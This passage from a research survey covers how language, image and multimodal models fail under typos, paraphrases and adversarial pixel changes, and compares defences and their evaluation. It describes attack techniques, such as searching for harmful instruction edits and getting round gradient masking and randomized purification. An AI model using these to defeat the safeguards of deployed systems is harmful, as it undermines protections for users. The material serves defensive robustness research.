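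This supports the idea that text edits do much of their damage by making large jumps, so a search adds less. However, the loss seems to include the substituted tokens themselves, which would be improbable in any passage, so part of the increase may come from the edit itself rather than from its effect on the model.

The measurements inside the model are harder to interpret. Typing errors and random characters changed the internal values most, but they also change the number of tokens, so the comparison is often between two different tokens. In another test on GPT-2, the researchers restored the clean outputs of attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, one at a time. After token swaps, restoring heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to brought the loss closer to normal than restoring other heads did, with a rank correlation of 0.74. This correlation doesn't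 show that copying causes the recovery. The models are also very small by current standards.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They used 500 MMLU questions, each rewritten in six ways, for example with a different sentence structure or a misleading detail. Qwen got 8.1% of the rewrites wrong for questions it had originally answered correctly, and Gemma got 7.2% wrong.

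Three measurements predicted most of these failures: the right answer's lead over its closest rival on the original question, how far the rewrite moved the internal values for the prompt's last token by a certain layer, and how much that distance grew or shrank over the next few layers. Together they ranked a failing rewrite as riskier than a harmless one 95.3% of the time for Qwen and 91.0% for Gemma. The original lead alone did so 86.9% and 78.7% of the time, which means many of the failures came from answers that had been only narrowly right.

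The growth measurement describes one pair of inputs, whereas a Lipschitz constant describes the worst possible pair. It is also unclear how well the measurement works as a predictor on new material. When Hu and colleagues applied the same formula to Qwen on questions from another test, ReClor, it scored 92.6%, while the original lead alone scored 95.6%. Only 15 rewrites failed on ReClor, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

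Hu and colleagues had first tried a linear prediction, multiplying the change in Qwen's middle layer by the gradient of the final scores, much as HotFlip estimates the effect of a swap. This ranked the rewrites correctly only 68.3% of the time, worse than ranking them by the original lead alone. In this experiment, at least, a linear estimate from the middle of the network poorly predicted what the remaining layers would do.

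The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Hu and colleagues prove that two internal changes of equal length can have different effects on the same score. They tested this on 72 of Qwen's failures by moving the last token's internal values in layer 54 of 64 halfway back to those of the original question. This restored the right answer in 51.4% of cases, while random changes of the same size did so in 2.8%. The experiment is stronger evidence than the predictions because the researchers changed the internal values and saw the answer change. In a larger set of 187 failures, fully replacing the last token's values restored the right answer in 80.7% of cases, so some of the damage must affect the answer in another way.

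Researchers found no single direction that always causes failure. When they put the answer options of ReClor questions in four orders, 28 of 32 harmful rewrites caused an error in only one order, and none did so in all four. A rewrite that causes an error in one version of a question can therefore be harmless in another, which may be why these failures seem erratic to users.

Some of the MMLU failures may not be mistakes, because the rewrites may have changed the task. In an AI-assisted check of 100 questions, three of the six kinds of rewrite failed a strict test of whether the task had stayed the same. When Hu and colleagues kept only the rewrites that passed, the predictions remained about as accurate, but only 19 failures were left. The main experiments also measured only the choice between four letters, so they don't show how such internal shifts build up over a long written answer.

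## What defences achieve, and how they are tested

The simplest defence is to correct the input before it reaches the model. *ProTIP* compares three free correction tools placed in front of Stable Diffusion. Across 36 prompts with random letter errors, a small program called Autocorrect helped most. Spelling checkers are best suited to this kind of error. They miss typos that form real words, such as "a red bell" for "a red ball".

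A language model can use context to make better corrections. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested this on instructions for three classification tasks. They searched for edits to each instruction that lowered accuracy, such as changing "Evaluate the sentiment" to "Evaluane the sentiment" or "Estimating the emotion". The table shows the percentage of correct answers lost, averaged over Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 Large.

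| Defence | Character edits | Word replacements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 17.4 |
| Replace words to make the text more probable | 11.0 | 18.2 |
| Vote over several rewritten instructions | 3.7 | 13.0 |
| Train for similar internal values | 5.3 | 11.3 |
| Model repairs the instruction | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Model trained to repair instructions | 3.0 | 7.2 |

In the last two rows, the model repeats the repair until the instruction stops changing, up to five times. Without special training, repeated repair removed about 80% of the loss from character edits but only 28% of the loss from word replacements. A replacement such as "Estimating the emotion" contains no misspelling, so the model has little to correct. Training helped with such replacements, but the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar instructions because some of the training examples came from PromptBench, which also supplied the test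 instructions.

Repair requires extra runs of the model. An application that uses one instruction for thousands of inputs can repair that instruction once, but a chatbot would have to check every message. For glitch tokens, GlitchPatch avoids most of these extra runs by storing its replacements in a table.

### Cleaning pictures

Compression and smoothing need the least computation of the methods for cleaning images, but the protection they give is uneven. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, JPEG compression hardly weakened the attack, while averaging neighbouring pixels weakened it considerably.

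Diffusion purification, a more elaborate defence, adds some random noise to the picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it before the picture goes to a classifier. The usual explanation is that the noise overwhelms the perturbation and the diffusion model then restores something close to the original picture.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved altered pictures further from the originals. They changed CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 8/255 per colour value, then purified them. With a standard sampler, the average distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64 and structural similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The distance also grew with a deterministic sampler, on ImageNet pictures, and when the perturbation was random noise.

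Liu and Wei attribute the protection to two other effects. The first is compression of differences, which is unrelated to JPEG compression. If the random draws stay the same, purification moves an original and its altered version to a new place, but leaves them much closer together than before. For a purifier $f$ with fixed random draws, they define the compression rate of a perturbation $\eta$ as

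$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|}{\|\eta\|}.$$

A rate of 0.231 shrinks a perturbation of 8/255 to roughly 1.8/255, which is often too small to change the classifier's answer. The table shows how the rate and the classifier's accuracy under attack change with the amount of noise the program adds.

| Noise step | Compression rate | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1 |
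| 20 | 0.420 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7 |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3 |

Liu and Wei predicted these accuracies fairly well without attacking the purifier. They measured how large a perturbation the classifier alone could withstand on each picture, then used the compression rate to estimate how many pictures would still be classified correctly under attack. At step 100 they predicted 26.0%, and the measured accuracy was 23.7%. For a second sampler they predicted 40.9%, and the measured accuracy was 34.9%. The compression rate is an average over random directions, but an attacker can search for directions that purification compresses less.

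A simple case shows why purification can shrink a perturbation without erasing the picture. Suppose a set of pictures follows a Gaussian distribution. A denoising step of size $h$ multiplies the difference between two pictures by $1-h/\sigma^2$ in a direction where the pictures have variance $\sigma^2$. With $h=0.5$, the difference is halved where the variance is 1 but keeps 99% of its size where the variance is 50. Real pictures vary a lot in a few directions, such as the shape of an object, and hardly at all in most others. A faint perturbation lies mainly in those other directions, so denoising shrinks it and leaves the object mostly unchanged.

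This evidence that denoising reduces small differences is more direct than Ghane and colleagues' comparison of runs from independent noise. But it covers only the later part of denoising, starting from a moderately noisy picture.

The second effect is randomness. Purifying the same picture twice with different random draws moves it in quite different directions, with an average correlation of 0.22. A perturbation that an attacker finds using one set of draws may therefore fail against another. Liu and Wei found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% when the draws varied between the attack and the test to 23.7% when both used the same draws. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

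Liu and Wei count only the lower figures as genuine robustness. This standard is strict, because an outsider normally can't know the draws in advance. Secret draws can protect against a single attempt, but much less against someone who can keep trying. If an altered picture has a 10% chance of fooling the classifier on each submission, the chance that at least one of 20 submissions succeeds is 88%.

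### Training on harmful changes

Training can also make the model itself less sensitive. Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues put into its standard form, looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even after the worst allowed change:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

For each batch of training pictures, adversarial training uses projected gradient descent to find a harmful perturbation $\delta$, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer on the altered pictures. A ten-step search adds ten passes through the model to every update, so training takes about eleven times as much computation. Liu and Wei note that training against one kind of attack usually weakens a model against others.

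For text, searching through tokens during training would be slower still, so many methods change the embeddings or the model's internal values instead. Latent adversarial training adds a perturbation to one layer's internal values and trains the model to answer well despite it.

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, adapted this method to paraphrases. They first compared 100 user requests with ten rewordings of each in Llama-2-13b-chat. The rewording that led to the worst answer tended to lie further from the original in the model's internal values, though the rank correlation was a moderate 0.36. Hu and colleagues later used a similar distance to help predict which rewritten questions would fail.

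Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), therefore looks for a distant perturbation that still behaves like a paraphrase. With the weights fixed, it solves

$$\max_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_\delta-J_0|\le\epsilon,$$

where $J_0$ is the loss on the desired answer without the perturbation and $J_\delta$ the loss with it. The limit on the loss stands in for unchanged meaning, on the reasoning that a good paraphrase shouldn't make the right answer much less probable. The program enforces the limit with a penalty that grows whenever the search exceeds it. It then fixes $\delta$ and adjusts the weights to reduce $J_\delta$. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, LAP searches for the largest change that does little harm, and not for the most harmful change of a given size.

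Fu and Barez compared LAP with other ways of training Llama 3 8B. One adds 10,000 paraphrased requests to the training data. Another, consistency training, also penalises different outputs for an original $x$ and its paraphrase $x'$. A typical form of the loss is

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big),$$

where the second term is zero when the two inputs lead to identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. This term alone doesn't make the answers right, since two equally wrong answers satisfy it perfectly.

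The table gives win rates, in percent, against GPT-4's answer to the original request, as judged by GPT-4o mini. The worst rate is the win rate on the least successful wording of each request.

| Training | Original wording | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.06 | 1.44 | 15.39 |
| Added paraphrases | 11.47 | 1.77 | 13.75 |
| Consistency training | 10.78 | 3.09 | 11.64 |
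| Latent adversarial training | 10.97 | 2.04 | 14.98 |
| LAP | 12.56 | 1.99 | 15.48 |

LAP raised the worst rate by about half a percentage point. Consistency training raised it by three times as much but lowered the average. LAP raised the worst rate more on two other models, by 1.6 points for Mistral-7B and 4.0 for Llama-2-13b, though the Llama-2-13b figure comes from only 40 requests.

These gains are uncertain. In a second experiment with LAP on Llama 3 8B, Fu and Barez report a worst rate of 4.98%, compared with 1.99% in the main comparison. That 3-point difference is larger than LAP's 0.55-point advantage over ordinary fine-tuning in the main comparison. Even with LAP, the best wording of each request won 49.79% of the time and the worst won 1.99%, though some of that gap could come from ordinary variation among eleven answers.

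### Finding the part that changed

Comparing whole outputs can hide a serious error. A summary of a medical article may keep nearly every sentence and change only the dose. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, therefore split the outputs into segments, usually at punctuation marks. Their program matches each segment from the clean input with similar segments from the altered input and calculates its drift $d_u$, which is small if the meaning has hardly changed. For $U$ segments, the training loss includes

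$$\frac1U\sum_{u=1}^U d_u+\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{u=1}^U e^{\beta d_u}.$$

The first term is the average drift, and the second is close to the largest drift when $\beta$ is high. Suppose nine segments drift by 0.02 and one by 0.6. The average is 0.078, but with $\beta=20$ the second term is about 0.6, so the program concentrates on the segment that drifted most. A further penalty discourages large changes to the model's weights during fine-tuning.

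Li and colleagues tested the method on small models that summarised articles altered with typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases. On news articles, they report that summary quality fell 81% less than with SMART, an earlier consistency method. They base this on an average loss of 0.0012, but the three losses they list (0.0006, 0.0015 and 0.0057) average 0.0026, which makes the reduction about 60%. The average would be 0.0012 if the first two were slight gains in quality instead of losses. In either case, SMART lost less than 1% of its quality score, so there was little room for improvement.

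Results on biomedical articles were mixed. With Mistral-7B, the new method reduced the average loss of quality from 12.4% to 7.5%, but the summaries drifted further from their clean versions than with SMART. With a small T5 model, the summaries stayed much closer to their clean versions, but typing errors changed the quality score by 32%, compared with 5% for SMART. The method penalises drift, but less drift evidently doesn't always mean more stable quality.

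### Encoders trained to resist attacks

To protect a multimodal model from altered pictures, developers can replace its image encoder and keep most of the language model's abilities. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) connects the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B to two large encoders, with 632 million and one billion weights, that had adversarial training with a budget of 4/255. It compares them with the ordinary CLIP encoder, which has 304 million weights, and with FARE and Sim-CLIP, two versions of CLIP that received adversarial training only at the end.

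An encoder can resist attacks meant to change the labels it assigns and still be a poor source of information for a language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* therefore tests how well a linear map can convert each encoder's embeddings into CLIP's. Large encoders retained much of CLIP's ability to recognise things it was not specifically trained on, but medium-sized ones did less well.

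Size may not be the main reason for the difference between the large and medium-sized encoders. The large ones learned first from captioned pictures from the web, with adversarial changes included, and then from ImageNet. The medium-sized ones learned only from labelled pictures, so they never had to connect a picture with a sentence. Some resistant encoders also failed outright, as in LLaVA's description of the vase of roses. The encoders were trained against changes of up to 4/255, a quarter of the 16/255 at which O-Attack and VISTA had their highest success rates.

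Image generators have the corresponding weakness in their text encoders. *Robustness in Both Domains* introduces LEAF, which trains CLIP's text encoder on harmful character edits. LEAF improved the pictures generated from misspelt prompts and made searching for pictures by caption more reliable when the captions contained such edits. The encoder also remained useful with image encoders that had already been adversarially trained. But LEAF can't help when the prompt is encoded correctly and the denoiser still leaves out an object.

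### A guarantee from random noise

Training and cleaning come with no promise about attacks that nobody has tried. Randomised smoothing gives one for classifiers. It runs the classifier on many copies of a picture, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this label can't change if the picture moves by less than

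$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability of the most common label under noise, $p_B$ is the probability of the second most common, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the certified radius is 0.64 for pixel values from 0 to 1.

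A radius of 0.64 is small for a full-sized picture. Shifting all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel picture by the same amount produces a distance about 388 times that amount, so the guarantee covers a uniform shift of only about 0.0016, less than half of 1/255. A larger $\sigma$ can extend the radius, but the classifier then has to recognise noisier pictures. Some researchers use a diffusion model to remove the noise before the picture reaches the classifier.

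Certification also takes many runs, because the program has to estimate the probabilities. Even if all of 100 noisy copies receive the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.933. With $\sigma=0.5$ this certifies a radius of 0.75, and 1,000 matching copies would raise it to 1.23.

The proof does not show that a small change preserves meaning. This rarely matters for images, because a tiny change in every colour value almost never changes what a picture shows. In text, there may be no other token within a small distance of a token's embedding, so a guarantee over that distance would cover no real edit. A limit on the number of edited characters or words does apply to real text, but a single edit can change a sentence's meaning by removing "not", so a model that ignored every such edit would give wrong answers.

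Voting can help with text even when it offers no guarantee. Agrawal and colleagues found that voting over several rewritten instructions reduced the average loss by 33%. They also tried a smoothing-inspired method, which masks important words and replaces them with likelier ones. This increased the average loss by 16%, probably because the likelier word isn't necessarily the one the user meant.

### Estimating the risk from random errors

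For image generators, *ProTIP* replaces the promise that no small change matters with an estimate of how often one does. For a prompt $x$ and randomly altered versions $x'$, it estimates

$$R(x)=\sum_{x'}\Pr(x')\,I(x'),$$

where $I(x')$ is 1 if the pictures still match the original prompt as well as before, and 0 if they have become worse.

A program makes typing errors in, say, 10% of a prompt's words. It discards an altered version if CLIP's text encoder rates it as too different from the original. The generator then draws pictures from both prompts, and CLIP scores how well each picture matches the original wording. Pictures from the same prompt vary, so a statistical test decides whether the altered prompt's scores are lower overall. The test checks the results at up to five stages and stops early if the outcome is clear. For one prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 347 of 400 altered versions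 passed, and the test settled 246 of these at the first stage.

The program also decides how many altered prompts to try. If a share $\hat R_n$ of the first $n$ has passed, it declares the prompt safe at a target level $b$ as soon as

$$\hat R_n-\sqrt{\frac{0.6\ln(\log_{1.1}n+1)+\tfrac{1}{1.8}\ln(24/\sigma)}{n}}\ \ge\ b.$$

The subtracted margin allows for chance, and $\sigma$ here is the accepted risk of error. Checking again after every new version would normally increase the chance of a lucky pass, but the margin is wide enough to cover that. If 291 of 300 versions pass and the accepted risk is 5%, the estimate is 0.97 and the margin is 0.14, which gives 95% confidence that at least 83% of such errors are harmless.

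The published results seem to use a narrower margin than the formula requires. Prompts met a target of 0.8 after 70 to 100 altered versions. But the proof needs natural logarithms, and with those the margin at 100 versions is above 0.2 at any confidence level, so even a prompt with a perfect record would miss the target. The results fit base-10 logarithms, and the paper's appendix also treats the logarithms as base 10. If the results were calculated that way, the margins are about a third too narrow and the stated confidence levels do not hold. The shares of harmless errors remain valid because they are simple counts.

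Even with the correct margin, the guarantee leaves out several things:

- It covers random errors only. A target of 0.8 allows one altered prompt in five to spoil the pictures, and a search could look for exactly those.
- It treats every verdict of the picture test as correct. But the test's settings give it only a 70% chance of detecting a drop in scores of half a standard deviation.
- It relies on CLIP to judge the pictures, and CLIP can miss errors such as a wrong action.
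- It excludes typing errors that change CLIP's text embedding too much. Stable Diffusion reads prompts through CLIP, so the filter may remove some of the errors that confuse the generator most.

The guarantee applies to one prompt, one generator and one way of introducing errors. *ProTIP* covers Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and SDXL-Turbo, and there appear to be no later tests on newer generators.

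### Why a defence can look too strong

A defence that passes a test has withstood only a particular attack. That attack may have used too few steps, started from an unlucky point or faced a limit that ruled out the harmful changes. Random changes, such as Brittlebench's typing errors, are an even weaker test.

A defence can also hide the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the pixels. A slightly larger change can still push a pixel to the next level and alter the model's answer. An attacker can get round the defence by keeping the rounding when running the model, but calculating the gradient as if rounding left the pixels unchanged.

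Randomness also hides gradients, because the gradient points in a different direction on each run. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many runs, but Liu and Wei found that this helped less than researchers had assumed. Perturbations found with different random draws had an average correlation of 0.08, and averaging raised the correlation with the best attack on a particular draw only to 0.17. Liu and Wei describe the averaged attack as a kind of transfer, because it targets the purifier's average behaviour but is tested on a single run.

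To examine why alignment matters so much, they also took a classifier without purification and gradually rotated a perturbation from a random direction towards a harmful one, keeping its length the same. Accuracy typically fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the rotation. The harmful directions therefore seem to form a fairly broad region with a sharp edge. An attack that points slightly outside that region can fail completely and make the defence look sound.

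The measured accuracy of DiffPure, a purification method from 2022, fell sharply in later tests. Its developers reported 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks. Later researchers attacked it with full gradients averaged over random draws and measured 46.84%. A third group fixed the draws, as Liu and Wei did, and measured 16.8%. The first drop came from a better attack on the same random defence. In the third test the attacker also knew the draws, so the second drop shows how much of the remaining protection depended on keeping them secret.

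Such reversals are why adaptive testing is the standard. The tester assumes that the attacker knows the defence, and designs an attack against it whose search includes any step that cleans the input. The attack should run until more steps or random restarts stop helping. The search is probably faulty if it has full access to the model but works less well than a perturbation transferred from another model, or if accuracy stays high when the attacker may change the picture without limit.

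Few of the text defences meet this standard. Agrawal and colleagues searched for harmful instructions, but apparently ran the search on the model without its repair step. A search that included this step could look for edits that the model repairs wrongly. Fu and Barez used a fixed set of paraphrases, and Li and colleagues used random errors and automatic rewording. These two sets of results are relevant to ordinary users, who don't adapt to a defence, but they don't show how well the models would withstand a targeted search. Forgers can also adapt to the tools that protect artists' pictures, so those tools face the same problem.

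### Accuracy on clean inputs, and size

Making a model more robust often lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a model that learns to ignore the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues loses useful information. Purification lowers accuracy more directly, since adding more noise compresses perturbations further but also destroys more of the picture. At noise step 100, the classifier correctly labelled about 86% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and Liu and Wei report that clean accuracy falls substantially at much higher noise levels.

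Some defences reduce performance on unaltered inputs more than others. Instruction repair hardly affected accuracy on clean instructions, because the model left them almost unchanged. LAP lowered Llama 3 8B's win rate on the original wording from 15.06% to 12.56% but raised Mistral-7B's from 7.85% to 11.05%. On six standard benchmarks, LAP changed each model's average score by less than one point. Ordinary latent adversarial training lowered Llama's average by nearly three points, almost entirely because of a large drop on one science test.

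There is no clear evidence that larger models are more robust by default. In Brittlebench, word-level changes hurt small and large models by similar amounts. In the study by Agrawal and colleagues, Llama 3 8B lost 19.2% of its correct answers after harmful edits to the instruction, while the much smaller Flan-T5 Large lost only 5.9%, although the two models also differ in design and training. The strongest evidence that scale helps comes from image encoders. The larger ones combined resistance to attack with broad recognition, but their adversarial training also used far more data.
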